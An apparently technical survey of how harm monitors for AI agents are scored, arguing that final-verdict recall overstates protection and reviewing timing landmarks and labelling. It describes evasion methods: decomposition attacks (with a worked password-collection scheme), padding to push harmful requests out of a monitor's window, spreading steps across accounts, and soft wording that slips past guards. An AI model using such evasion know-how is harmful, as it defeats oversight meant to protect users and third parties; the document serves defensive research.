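# Scoring when a harm monitor raises its flag

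## Stateful monitors and how they are usually scored

A harm monitor is a separate system that reads an AI system's interaction and flags anything it classifies as harmful. The interaction may be a conversation with a user or the run of an AI agent, which is a language model working in a loop. At each step, the model writes text or calls a tool, such as a web search or an email client, and reads the result. The ordered record of the text, tool calls and results is called a trajectory. Developers run monitors as a second layer of defence because people have found many ways around the model's own safety training.

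A monitor can raise its flag at any point in a trajectory, and the flag's value depends on when it comes. A flag raised just before an agent emails a stolen customer list lets someone stop the email, but one raised just after is too late to recall the list. Most evaluations ignore this timing and record only whether the monitor raised a flag.

### The parts of a monitor

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) define a monitor by its view, its cadence and its scoring function. The view is the part of the trajectory that the monitor may read, which can range from the latest message to everything so far. Some monitors read only the user's messages and the tool results. The cadence is the set of points at which the monitor gives a judgement. Some of the monitors they tested judged after every message, and others judged only after the agent's messages.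 A monitor can flag only when it judges, so one that judges only the agent's messages can't flag a request until the agent has answered it.

At each of these points the scoring function gives a suspicion score. For most of their monitors Pramod and colleagues used ordinary language models as scorers. Their basic prompts asked for two or three sentences of reasoning and then a number from 1 to 10, and for the models they ran on their own hardware they averaged five such answers. The deployer chooses a threshold, according to how many false alarms it can afford, and the first flag is the earliest turn at which the score reaches that threshold. Write C for the set of turns that the monitor judges, σ_t for the score at turn t and θ for the threshold. Then the first flag is

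t*(θ) = min { t ∈ C : σ_t ≥ θ },

and t* is infinite if no score gets that high. Suppose the scores over five turns are 2, 3, 6, 4 and 8. With a threshold of 6 the first flag falls on turn 3. With a threshold of 7 it falls on turn 5, and with a threshold of 9 the monitor never flags.

A monitor's place in the system also affects what its flag can prevent. *StepGuard* (2026) distinguishes two uses of the same guard model. The model can diagnose a completed trajectory, or it can check the history and the agent's proposed action before that action runs. Only the check before execution can prevent the action. *THRD* (2026), a defence against multi-turn attacks, has a component that evaluates each response after the user has received it and feeds the result into the decision at the next turn. Two monitors can therefore both flag on evidence from turn 7, but one withholds the turn 7 response while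 the other can only act at turn 8.

### Stateless and stateful monitoring

A stateless monitor judges each turn by itself. One example is the "myopic" monitor in *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems. It sends each new message and tool call separately to a small judge model, without the conversation history or the judge's earlier judgements. The judge returns a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the monitor blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold, which is 0.5 by default.

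This design takes little compute because it reads each message only once, but it is easy to evade with a decomposition attack, which splits a harmful request into steps that each look harmless. In one trajectory from the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, a user asks an agent, roughly, to look up a company's staff portal, draft a notice in the style of the IT department, open an email account, send the notice to the staff, and save the replies in a spreadsheet. Most of these requests would pass as ordinary office work, but together they are a scheme to collect passwords. A judge that sees only "open an email account" has no grounds to flag it, and a lower threshold will not help much, because plenty of honest users open email accounts.

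A stateful monitor judges each turn using earlier turns as well as the current one. When the request for an email account arrives, the monitor also considers the imitation IT notice. In the notation of Pramod and colleagues, the probability of a harmful aim stays near zero given only the latest message but rises towards one given the whole trajectory.

The simplest way to carry state is to show the monitor everything so far. The compute required then grows roughly with the square of the trajectory's length, because the monitor rereads the whole history at every turn. Keeping only the most recent messages takes less compute, but Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that an attacker can defeat this by padding with enough innocent queries to push the harmful ones out of the window. They instead kept a buffer of up to 30 of the most suspicious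 prompts from a user's whole history. They measured the gain in AUC, which is how well a monitor ranks harmful cases above harmless ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The buffer raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller guard model they had trained on examples of the attack. Padding still drove up false alarms for every classifier they tried.

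Pramod and colleagues also found that history helps. On decomposition attacks, a monitor that read the whole conversation had a higher AUC than one that read only the current message on all nine models that ran both, by 0.033 to 0.089. However, the first monitor rated the intent of all the tasks together, while the second rated the agent's current action. Adding the history while still asking about the agent's action gives a cleaner comparison, and doing so raised AUC from 0.904 to 0.952 on the model Gemma 4.

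More context can also make a monitor less accurate if it rates the wrong thing. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants an instruction in a web page or email that the agent will read. Every injection trajectory in the benchmark contained such an instruction, including the harmless ones, where the agent ignored it. The monitor that rated the whole conversation fell to an AUC of 0.521, close to chance. A monitor given the same history but told to rate the agent's own action had an AUC of 0.985.

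A monitor can also keep state across conversations. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who spread the steps of an attack over several user accounts, so that no single conversation contains them all. Its monitor groups similar requests from different accounts and asks a language model to judge each suspicious group as a whole. With 100 times as much harmless traffic as attack traffic, it caught 65.8 percent of attacks while refusing something in 1.47 percent of harmless conversations. The best monitor limited to one conversation caught 55 percent at the same rate of refusals in harmless conversations.

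### Recall, false-positive rate and the other standard metrics

The usual metrics come from document or image classification, where each item gets one label and one prediction. Recall is the share of harmful trajectories that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless trajectories that it flags. Accuracy is the share of all trajectories that it classifies correctly.

F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged trajectories that really are harmful. It is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR / (P + R), and is high only when both are high. The problem with F1 is that precision depends on how common harm is in the test set. In the table, an invented monitor has a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 10 percent throughout, and only the number of harmless trajectories changes.

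| | 100 harmful, 100 harmless | 100 harmful, 9,900 harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful trajectories flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless trajectories flagged | 10 | 990 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 90% | 8.3% |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

The monitor's F1 has dropped by five sixths even though the monitor has not changed. Misuse is rare in real traffic and common in benchmarks, so Pramod and colleagues leave F1 out and report recall at a false-positive rate of at most 10 percent. Accuracy has a different weakness, since a monitor that never flags anything would be 99 percent accurate in the right-hand column.

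AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. A monitor that judges turn by turn produces many scores per trajectory, so the evaluator must reduce them to one. The maximum is the natural choice because a trajectory is flagged at a given threshold exactly when its highest score reaches that threshold. The maximum is the same whether it occurs on the second turn or the last.

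### Final-verdict scoring

All five metrics require a single yes or no, or a single score, per trajectory. Final-verdict scoring provides this by recording whether the monitor ever flagged the trajectory, regardless of when.

Evaluators get a single answer for a whole trajectory in two ways, and *AgentDoG* (2026), which presents a guard model for agents, uses both. For most models, the evaluation gives the model the complete trajectory in one prompt and asks for a one-word answer, "safe" or "unsafe". ShieldGemma, an older guard model, cannot process texts that long, so the evaluation feeds it the trajectory in segments and labels the whole trajectory unsafe if any segment is. This second method could also record the position of the first unsafe segment, but the evaluation keeps only the overall label.

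According to *PROACT-Agent* (2026), safety guardrails conventionally judge after completion. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) lists five agent safety benchmarks that give one binary verdict per finished run, and points out that accuracy, precision, recall and F1 all lose the timing when results are aggregated. One exception is *PrefixGuard* (2026), which covers monitors that warn of failing agent runs and reports how early the first alert arrives alongside recall and the false-alarm rate.

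### The rules of a fair replay

Researchers usually score timing by replaying recorded trajectories to a monitor as if they were happening live. The result is meaningful only if the replay follows three rules.

The monitor gets one turn at a time. At turn t, it may use whatever it has stored and any of turns 1 to t within its view, and it must give its score before turn t + 1 arrives. PROACT-Agent reproduces this setup by turning a finished run into a series of growing prefixes. Pramod and colleagues let their monitors score every trajectory to the end and stored all the scores, so that anyone can later apply a different threshold without running the models again. This works only if the threshold doesn't affect what the monitor remembers. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues ran a separate replay for every setting of their cross-account monitor, where the settings help decide which requests the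 monitor groups together.

The monitor gets no look-ahead, meaning no information that a live monitor would lack at that point. Showing it later turns breaks this rule and makes the task much easier. *HINTBench* (2026) reports a best average F1 of 80.34 out of 100 on full trajectories and 64.43 on prefixes that stopped just after the first risky action, though some of that gap may come from the different mix of test cases. Using the length of the run also breaks the rule, though less obviously. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) examines monitors that read an agent's reasoning for signs that it will obey an injected instruction. Scoring such monitors after 30 percent of the reasoning, for example, overstates their performance, because a live monitor can count the tokens (word fragments) written so far but cannot tell what fraction of the total they are. Counted in tokens, the strong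 monitors reached an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 after 256 tokens on one set of tasks, but needed 1,024 tokens to reach 0.81 to 0.82 on another. Advance information about the attack is a similar problem. The myopic monitor in *ORBIT* receives blocking criteria written for the type of attack under test, which a deployed monitor may not have.

Only a monitor's first flag counts. A monitor that flags at turns 2 and 7 is scored on the flag at turn 2, even if the one at turn 7 is better placed. In deployment, the first flag would stop the run or bring in a human reviewer, so the later turns would not have happened as recorded. A replay therefore cannot show how an attacker would respond to being blocked.

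### A ten-turn attack and four monitors

An invented decomposition attack shows how the metrics differ. It lasts ten turns, each with one user request and the AI system's response. Five of the ten responses deliver unequal parts of the payload, the harmful content the user is after. The first harmful commitment comes at turn 4. Turn 7 is the sufficiency turn, the first turn whose response gives the user enough to carry out the harmful aim. Four monitors, W, X, Y and Z, each replay the attack under the rules above.

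| Turn | Payload in this response | Total delivered if nobody intervenes | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | Monitor W first flags |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | First harmful commitment |
| 5 | 15% | 25% | Monitor X first flags |
| 6 | 15% | 40% | |
| 7 | 40% | 80% | Sufficiency turn; monitor Y first flags |
| 8 | 20% | 100% | Last of the payload |
| 9 | 0% | 100% | |
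| 10 | 0% | 100% | Monitor Z first flags |

All four monitors flag the one harmful trajectory in this example, so each has 100 percent recall and accuracy on it. Their false-positive rates are undefined because the example contains no harmless trajectories. If any number of harmless trajectories were added and all four monitors flagged the same ones, their accuracy and F1 would still be identical, even though monitor W flagged the attack two turns before anything harmful had happened and monitor Z flagged it two turns after the user had the whole payload.

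## Why a correct final verdict overstates protection

The argument that final-verdict scoring overstates protection has three premises:

1. A flag protects someone only if it arrives while the outcome can still change.
2. Final-verdict scoring counts a flag the same wherever in the trajectory it falls.
3. Evidence of harm accumulates over a trajectory, so a monitor is often most accurate when the harm is nearly done.

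The first two claims are enough to show that recall can exceed the protection a monitor gives. The claim about accumulating evidence is empirical and is the reason to expect many flags to come too late.

How long the outcome can still change depends on the harm. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks the last preventable step in each unsafe agent run, the latest step at which stopping the agent still averts the harm. When scoring guard models, it counts an intervention after that step as a failure, the same as no intervention. If the harm is a data leak, the last preventable step is the one that sends the data. A fraudulent bank transfer that clears overnight leaves more time.

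### Recall as the sum of three shares

The harm window runs from the first harmful commitment to the completion of the harmful aim. A first flag on a harmful trajectory must fall before the window, inside it or after it. Pramod and colleagues therefore split recall into three parts:

recall = early share + timely share + late share

Each share is a fraction of all harmful trajectories, including those that the monitor never flags. If the window runs from turn a to turn b, then over the harmful trajectories

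P(t* < ∞) = P(t* < a) + P(a ≤ t* ≤ b) + P(b < t* < ∞).

Recall is the sum of the early, timely and late shares, so the timely share can never exceed recall, and the two are equal only when the monitor has no early or late flags. Suppose a monitor flags 90 of 100 harmful trajectories, 35 of them early, 40 inside the window and 15 late. Its recall is 90 percent, but its timely share is only 40 percent. Recall would still be 90 percent if all 90 flags were timely or if none were.

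In the ten-turn attack, the window opens at turn 4. Monitor W's flag at turn 2 is early, the flags of monitors X and Y at turns 5 and 7 are timely, and monitor Z's flag at turn 10 is late. All of monitor W's recall is therefore early share, and all of monitor Z's is late share.

The identity holds at a single threshold. Raising the threshold can only delay a first flag or remove it, so a higher threshold may turn an early flag into a timely one while lowering recall. Pramod and colleagues choose the best threshold for each measure separately, within the same limit on false positives. The best timely share still cannot exceed the best recall, because it is at most the recall at its own threshold, which is at most the best recall. Most of their monitors recalled 78 to 96 percent of decomposition attacks, but timely shares ranged from 14 to 50 percent.

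### How evidence builds up over a trajectory

In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an attack a guard model must be given to detect it. Their benchmark has 2,653 harmful tasks for agents that operate a computer, each split into steps that look legitimate on their own. They gave four guard models the first step, then the first two steps, and so on up to the whole task. The table shows the percentage of inputs that each guard classified as unsafe.

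| Steps shown to the guard | Llama-Guard-3-8B | Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Qwen3Guard-4B | Qwen3Guard-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 4.11 | 2.30 | 1.36 | 0.87 |
| First two | 11.61 | 5.28 | 3.58 | 3.51 |
| First three | 22.04 | 11.46 | 9.52 | 10.32 |
| First four (1,296 longer tasks only) | 34.95 | 22.92 | 21.37 | 22.22 |
| All steps | 27.03 | 16.59 | 15.30 | 16.21 |

Every guard did better with more steps. Llama-Guard-3-8B's detection rate rose from 22.04 percent with the first three steps to 27.03 percent with all steps. Tasks with three steps or fewer give the guard the same text in both cases, so the whole rise comes from longer tasks, where it is about ten percentage points. The four-step figure of 34.95 percent isn't comparable with the all-steps figure because it covers only the 1,296 tasks with four or more steps.

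The guards read only the task descriptions, not the agent's tool calls or results. The figures therefore measure how flagging increases as requests accumulate, and they could differ for a monitor that watches the agent work. The benchmark also has no harmless tasks, so it can't rule out that the rise came from guards simply flagging longer text more often.

Agents given these tasks often did harm well before the last step. Feng and colleagues ran one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, in three agent frameworks and had a judge model rate the run so far at several points. The judge found harmful behaviour in 23 to 34 percent of runs after the first step and in 45 to 68 percent after the third. It was given the harmful objective and the agent's actions, a large advantage over the guards, so the difference between its figures and theirs does not measure how far the guards lag. But a guard that needed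 the whole task description would have flagged the harm too late in many of these runs.

A monitor with near-perfect final verdicts can also raise its flag late in the conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tests monitors on conversations with eight user turns. Ranking the conversations by their single most suspicious turn gave an AUC of 0.553, little better than chance. A trained stateful monitor reached 0.993 and raised its flag an average of 1.83 turns before the end. Neither figure shows whether that was soon enough, which depends on when the harm happened.

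*SafeDream* (2026) presents a system for the early detection of jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to ignore its safety training. It reports that stateless guards, which judge each turn independently, flag these attacks only after harmful content has appeared. The test set-up partly guarantees this result, because the guards read only the model's current response and had nothing harmful to find until the model wrote it.

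*PsychoPass* (2026) offers some evidence to the contrary. It uses the path a conversation takes to predict whether a six-turn attack will succeed, and its predictions were about as good by the second or third turn as with all six. However, it only had to separate successful attacks from failed ones, while a monitor in use has to separate attacks from ordinary conversations.

More context can reduce accuracy. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tests a detector that compares a conversation's gradient (the change that training on the text would make to a model's parameters) with a reference gradient for unsafe text. The detector's AUC fell steadily as the window grew from one turn to seven, most likely because harmless turns diluted the signal. Evidence often accumulates over a conversation, but whether it does depends on the attack and the monitor. The upper bound on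 timely detection holds whether or not evidence accumulates.

### Early flags prevent harm but exaggerate discernment

An early flag prevents the harm if it ends the conversation. If the system blocks the user when monitor W flags at turn 2, the user gets none of the payload. Monitor Y's flag is timely, but by then the user has at least 40 percent of the payload. When a flag always leads to a block, the protected share is the sum of the early and timely shares, and recall overstates protection only by the late share.

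Almost all of the gap that Pramod and colleagues found came from early flags, so their low timely shares don't mean that most of the attacks would have got past a monitor that blocks.

Early flags inflate the monitor's apparent ability to detect harm. High recall suggests that the monitor detected the harm, when it may have reacted to something else. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early flags and found that they often fell on preparatory steps that caused no direct harm. In one case, the conversation up to the flag contained nothing harmful.

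A monitor can prevent nearly all harm by flagging nearly every run. In the comparison by Gu and colleagues, the guard ShieldAgent failed to intervene by the last preventable step in only 4.7 percent of unsafe runs, the lowest rate of any monitor, but it also flagged 65.3 percent of safe runs.

Evaluators can identify a crude monitor by its false-positive rate, but they can miss subtler cases because the rate depends on which harmless trajectories they chose. Pramod and colleagues built a harder control from 1,644 "refusal twins", each of which copies a harmful trajectory up to some point, where the agent refuses instead of going along. When the agent refused at the first harmful commitment, monitors that rated its actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of the twins on most models, against a budget of 10 percent for ordinary harmless trajectories. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as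 false positives because the agent never acts harmfully, but a provider that wants to find malicious users could reasonably count them as correct.

Early flags also protect less if they don't lead straight to a block. A human reviewer who receives monitor W's flag will see two turns with no payload and may well dismiss the flag. If the system withholds only the response at turn 2, the user can continue at turn 3.

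Gu and colleagues scored monitors with and without regard to timing. Their untimed score combines recall with the share of safe runs that the monitor leaves alone. Their timed score replaces recall with the share of unsafe runs in which the monitor intervened by the last preventable step. The two scores had a correlation of 0.982, so ranking monitors by final verdict gives nearly the same order. However, the timed score gives credit for early flags, so it does not measure discernment. Both scores also include the same figure for safe runs, which ranged from 34.7 to 88.5 percent across monitors and raises the correlation. Even with a high correlation, final verdicts could greatly overstate protection if the overstatement is about the same size for every monitor.

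### What a late flag is still good for

Monitor Z's flag comes too late to keep the payload from the user. Felicia and colleagues, who contrast two detectors with equal accuracy and very different timing, grant that a flag on the final step still has forensic value. An investigator can use it to find out what the user took and who needs a warning. The provider can also close the account, and attackers who expect to lose their accounts may not try.

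Recall is close to the right measure when the monitor is used to close accounts or deter attackers. Closing an account after turn 10 stops the user's next attack about as well as closing it after turn 5, and deterrence depends mainly on how likely an attacker is to be caught at all. However, the benefit goes mostly to future victims, and it shrinks if banned users can easily open new accounts.

A late flag can help the current victim when someone can still undo part of the harm. In the password scheme described earlier, the company could reset its staff's passwords if it heard about the theft before the attacker used them. A company whose customer list has leaked has no such remedy. It makes sense to report the late share separately, since only some deployers can use those flags.

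### Recall on requests the model would have refused

Recall can also overstate protection because it counts flags on harmful requests the model would have refused anyway. Those flags prevent no harm, however early they come.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured this with 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. Each request has three versions: one only implies the aim, one states it directly and one states it bluntly. Language models and human annotators checked that the intent stayed the same. Karne then sampled eight responses to each version from the model Gemma-4-31B-IT and counted a request as answered if at least one response complied.

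The model answered more often when the requests were worded more softly. It answered 12 of the 647 requests when they were blunt, 71 when they were direct and 340 when they were indirect. Of the 647, 344 got only refusals in the blunt version and at least one answer in a softer version. The answers to softer versions might have been harmless, so two automated graders rated them against the original request. Both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344.

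Karne tested seven monitors on the same requests. Four were guard models that read the text. The other three, two trained probes and Latent Guard, read the target model's internal activations. Latent Guard compares a request's activations with those of known harmful and harmless prompts. Each monitor's threshold allowed it to flag 1 percent of 10,000 harmless prompts. The table's first three numeric columns show recall on the indirect versions. The last shows how many of the 344 requests got past the monitor in a wording that the model answered.

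| Monitor | All 647 requests | 307 refused | 340 answered | Missed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 43% | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 45% | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every monitor caught refused requests more often than answered ones, by a factor ranging from 1.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard to 6.4 for Llama Guard 3. The gap for gpt-oss-safeguard was wider with direct wording, where it caught 78 percent of the refused requests and 39 percent of the answered ones. AUC barely reflects this problem. The attention probe has an AUC of 0.92 on the indirect requests but misses 78 percent of those that the model answers.

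Karne traces the gap to a weakness that the model and the monitors share, which is treating blunt wording as a sign of harm. In one experiment, Karne took the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations on blunt and indirect versions of requests, then added it to the guard's activations as it read indirect requests that the model had answered. The text stayed the same, but the share the guard flagged rose from 26 percent to 100 percent. Combining the monitors helped little because they tend to miss the same requests. At the same 1 percent false positive rate, all seven together missed 184 of the 344, more than gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone.

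Training reduced the gap. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, and its recall on answered requests held out from training rose from 24 to 89 percent. The fine-tuned model also flagged 9.4 percent of a set of harmless prompts containing violent-sounding words (such as "how do I kill a Python process"), up from 0.4 percent before training.

This study uses only single-message requests in English, so it doesn't show how large the gap would be for decomposition attacks. Flags on refused requests also have some use. After a refusal, a user can reword the request and try again, and a flag on the first attempt gives the provider a reason to watch the account.

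Refusals can inflate a published recall figure, depending on what the test set counts as harmful. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that in some datasets a positive label means any jailbreak attempt, while in others it means only a successful one. If attempts count, flagging a request that the model refused raises the monitor's recall. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, the agent complies with the request in every harmful trajectory, so refusals do not inflate their recall figures.

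## Labelling the moment harm begins

To call a flag early or late, an evaluator needs a turn to compare it with. Monitor X flags the ten-turn attack at turn 5, which is one turn after the first harmful commitment but two turns before the user has enough to carry out the harmful aim. Five recent papers use nine different reference turns, or landmarks, between them. Most depend on what the agent does, and the rest depend on what the user receives.

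### Landmarks in the agent's actions

Felicia and colleagues study rogue agents, whose actions depart from their authorised task in ways that cause or risk harm. They label the divergence step, which is the first rogue step. For each kind of incident, they look for the smallest action that constitutes the violation. If an agent is moving a data pipeline and copies secret keys to an outside server at step 6, the divergence step is step 6, whatever the agent does later. In a misuse attack, the agent may be doing exactly what the user asks, so "authorised" has to mean permitted by the developer. The divergence step of the ten-turn attack is then turn 4.

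An agent working towards a harmful goal often does lesser harm on the way, so Pramod and colleagues use three landmarks. The evidence onset is the first agent message that commits to an action harmful in itself. The goal onset is the first agent message that commits to the overall harmful goal. The execution onset is the first tool call at or after the goal onset, or the goal onset itself if there is no such call. The harm window runs from the evidence onset to the execution onset.

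The password scheme described earlier shows how far apart these onsets can be. Its trajectory has 72 messages, numbered from 0. The agent writes the imitation IT notice at message 14, but drafting it does no harm by itself. The evidence onset is message 25, where the agent commits to sending the notice to staff. It then collects passwords and logs in as an employee. The goal onset is message 67, where it announces that it will email the company's financial data to the attacker, and the execution onset is message 68, where it does so. The window from evidence onset to execution onset covers 44 messages, compared with a median of 10 for decomposition attacks in the benchmark.

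The execution onset only approximates when the aim is completed, because an agent that needs three tool calls to finish reaches its execution onset at the first call. In the ten-turn attack, the evidence onset is turn 4. Suppose the AI system commits to the overall aim in its response at turn 7 and makes its next tool call at turn 8, which delivers the last of the payload. The goal onset is then turn 7, the execution onset is turn 8, and the harm window runs from turn 4 to turn 8.

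Gu and colleagues chose their three landmarks to teach a monitor what to do at each step. The first visible signal is the earliest agent action that shows concrete intent or preparation for the later harm. A risky request from the user doesn't count until the agent acts on it. The policy boundary is the earliest action that breaks the rules. The last preventable step is the last chance to avert the harm. The monitor should let the agent continue before the signal, ask a clarifying question between the signal and the boundary, and stop the agent at any step from the boundary to the last preventable one.

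Suppose the response at turn 3 of the ten-turn attack is harmless but visibly prepares for turn 4. The first visible signal is at turn 3, and the policy boundary is at turn 4. The last preventable step is turn 7, because withholding that response leaves the user without enough to carry out the aim.

### Landmarks in what the user receives

Some users want harmful knowledge, which they can get without the agent taking any action. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, therefore ask when the user has enough of it. Their monitor reads each response before the user does. Write g for the harmful aim, and x_t for the conversation delivered before turn t together with the new request and the response awaiting delivery. Suff(x_t, g) is 1 if this information would let a capable actor achieve g, and 0 otherwise. The sufficiency turn is

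t_suff = min { t : Suff(x_t, g) = 1 },

and it is infinite if no turn qualifies. Since x_t includes the undelivered response, a monitor that blocks at the sufficiency turn still keeps the user from having enough.

The sufficiency turn depends on what the system reveals, so two conversations with identical user messages can have different sufficiency turns. Suppose the user sends the same ten messages to a second AI system, which answers turn 7 only in general terms and supplies the missing details at turn 8. The sufficiency turn is 7 in the first conversation and 8 in the second. With a third system that never supplies the details, it is infinite. A monitor that reads only the user's messages has the same input in all three conversations. If it flags at turn 7, it is on time in the first, a turn early in the second, and flags an attack that never succeeds in the third. Real attackers adapt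 their messages to the replies, so exact matches like this are rare.

The definition does not specify how skilled the actor is. A trained chemist might have enough information to cause harm at turn 5 of a conversation, while a novice might still need more at turn 8, so the label depends on the skill level the evaluator assumes.

In *SafeDream* the landmark is the compliance point, the first response that at least two of three safety classifiers label as harmful. The classifiers (HarmBench, GPT-4o and MD-Judge) read each response on its own. This suits jailbreaks that end in an openly harmful answer, but it works less well for decomposition attacks, where each response may look harmless by itself and there is then no compliance point. In the ten-turn attack, if one classifier flags the response at turn 4, two flag the one at turn 6 and all three flag the one at turn 7, the compliance point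 is turn 6.

| Landmark | Question | Turn in the ten-turn attack |
|---|---|---|
| First visible signal | When did the agent's actions first show that harm was coming? | 3 |
| Divergence step | When did the agent first leave its authorised task? | 4 |
| Evidence onset | When did the agent first commit to something harmful in itself? | 4 |
| Policy boundary | When did the agent first break the rules? | 4 |
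| Compliance point | When did the model first give a response that looks harmful by itself? | 6 |
| Goal onset | When did the agent commit to the overall aim? | 7 |
| Sufficiency turn | When did the user first have enough to carry out the aim? | 7 |
| Last preventable step | When was the last chance to avert the harm? | 7 |
| Execution onset | When did the agent carry out the overall aim? | 8 |

Monitor Y's flag at turn 7 is exactly on time when measured against the sufficiency turn, but three turns late when measured against the evidence onset. A deployer who wants to know whether blocking would have worked needs the sufficiency turn or the last preventable step. The evidence onset is more useful for testing whether a monitor reacts to harm or to harmless preparation.

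### How researchers make the labels

Felicia and colleagues chose the divergence step before generating each trajectory. They told a language model to carry out a task in a set number of steps and to commit a given violation at the chosen step. A second model then read the result and located the divergence for itself, and the researchers sent any disagreement to human review. Four of the researchers, all with security engineering backgrounds, did the reviewing. According to the main text they reviewed every trajectory, but the appendix limits this to the disputed ones and a 20 percent sample of the rest.

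The reviewers' agreement on the divergence step was 0.82 by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the labellers agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If chance agreement were 10 percent, a kappa of 0.82 would mean the labellers agreed on about 84 percent of cases. This is high, but the task was probably easier than labelling real incidents, because each trajectory had one planned violation at one planned step.

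In a separate exercise, three security engineers read 100 rogue trajectories without knowing the labels and marked the first step that looked suspicious. Their consensus choice was the divergence step or one of the next three steps in 92 percent of the trajectories they flagged.

Pramod and colleagues took the goal onset from the dataset that supplied their attacks, which marks the request at which the harmful goal becomes achievable. For the evidence onset, they had a language model, Claude Opus 5, read 1,164 harmful decomposition trajectories from which they had removed the attacker's goal and the existing label. The model could choose only messages in which the agent announces a tool call, since a flag there can still stop the action. They instructed it to pick the first harmful action, not the worst one, and to exclude research on public sources, neutral preparation and drafts that the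 agent never sends.

To check the labels, Pramod and colleagues had 40 of the trajectories relabelled, once by the same model and once by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company.

| Agreement with the first labels, out of 40 | Same model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same message | 37 | 27 |
| Same verdict on whether to move the existing label | 40 | 33 |

The first column shows that Claude Opus 5 is consistent, but it could be consistently wrong. The second column is a better test, and exact agreement was only 67.5 percent. Allowing a difference of one announcement raised agreement to 75 percent. With only 40 trajectories, the 95 percent confidence interval for exact agreement runs from about 52 to 80 percent. The two models disagreed mainly about whether a particular action was harmful at all, so clearer instructions might help more than a more careful reader would.

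The labels also depend on the labelling procedure. Pramod and colleagues had an earlier set of evidence onsets for 548 of these trajectories, made with the goal and the existing label visible. After relabelling with both hidden, 212 trajectories kept the same onset, 294 had a different one, and 42 were labelled as having no harmful action. The median move was three messages later, but some labels moved 16 messages earlier or 21 later.

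Prompt injections are much easier to label because the harmful instruction arrives in a single tool result. Pramod and colleagues use a fixed rule that places the onset at the first agent message that acts on the instruction. Under this rule, the evidence onset and the goal onset are the same message.

Shen and colleagues label the sufficiency turn while they generate the attack. An attacking program tries different lines of questioning, and an automated evaluator checks after each response whether the conversation now contains enough to achieve the aim. The search stops the first time it does, and that turn becomes the label. All 8,000 harmful conversations in the dataset therefore end on their sufficiency turn, so a monitor tested on them can flag early, on time or never, but not late.

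In *SafeDream*, the votes of the three classifiers determined the compliance points and also served as training labels for the paper's own detector. None of the classifiers competes in the comparison, but if all three miss some kind of harm, the detector may learn to miss it too without lowering its scores. *SafeDream* acknowledges that shared blind spots could bias the labels.

Gu and colleagues had one model propose the three landmarks and another accept, revise or reject them. They then checked the last preventable step indirectly, by comparing each monitor's recall with the share of unsafe runs it flagged by that step. The two figures differed by at most 2.3 percentage points for 12 of the 14 monitors. If the labels had come too early, many good flags would have counted as late, and the gap would have been larger. But labels that came too late would also pass this test, because late flags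 would then count as timely. The labelling model, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the monitors compared.

### What a one-turn labelling error does

The effect of a wrong label depends on the type of score. An exact-turn score gives credit only when the first flag falls on the labelled turn, while a window score gives credit for a first flag anywhere between two labelled turns. The table shows which of the four monitors would get credit if the labels for the ten-turn attack were off by one turn.

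| Score | Label | Monitors with credit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact turn | Sufficiency turn at 7 (correct) | Y |
| Exact turn | Sufficiency turn at 6 | None |
| Exact turn | Sufficiency turn at 8 | None |
| Window | Turns 4 to 8 (correct) | X and Y |
| Window | Turns 3 to 8 | X and Y |
| Window | Turns 5 to 8 | X and Y |
| Window | Turns 4 to 7 | X and Y |
| Window | Turns 4 to 9 | X and Y |

If the labelled turn is off by one in either direction, monitor Y loses its exact-turn credit. An error of one turn at either end of the window doesn't change the scores, but monitor X would lose its credit if the window opened two turns late, at turn 6.

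The effect over many trajectories follows from where the flags fall. Let p_k be the share of harmful trajectories in which the first flag comes k turns after the true landmark, with negative k for flags that come before it. With perfect labels the exact-turn score is p_0. If a share e of the labels is wrong by one turn, half of them early and half late, and the errors are unrelated to the flags, the expected score becomes

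(1 − e) p_0 + (e / 2)(p_−1 + p_1).

If e is 30 percent, a perfect monitor scores 70 percent, and a monitor that is always one turn late scores 15 percent instead of zero. The two labelling models agree only about two thirds of the time, which suggests that errors on this scale are realistic.

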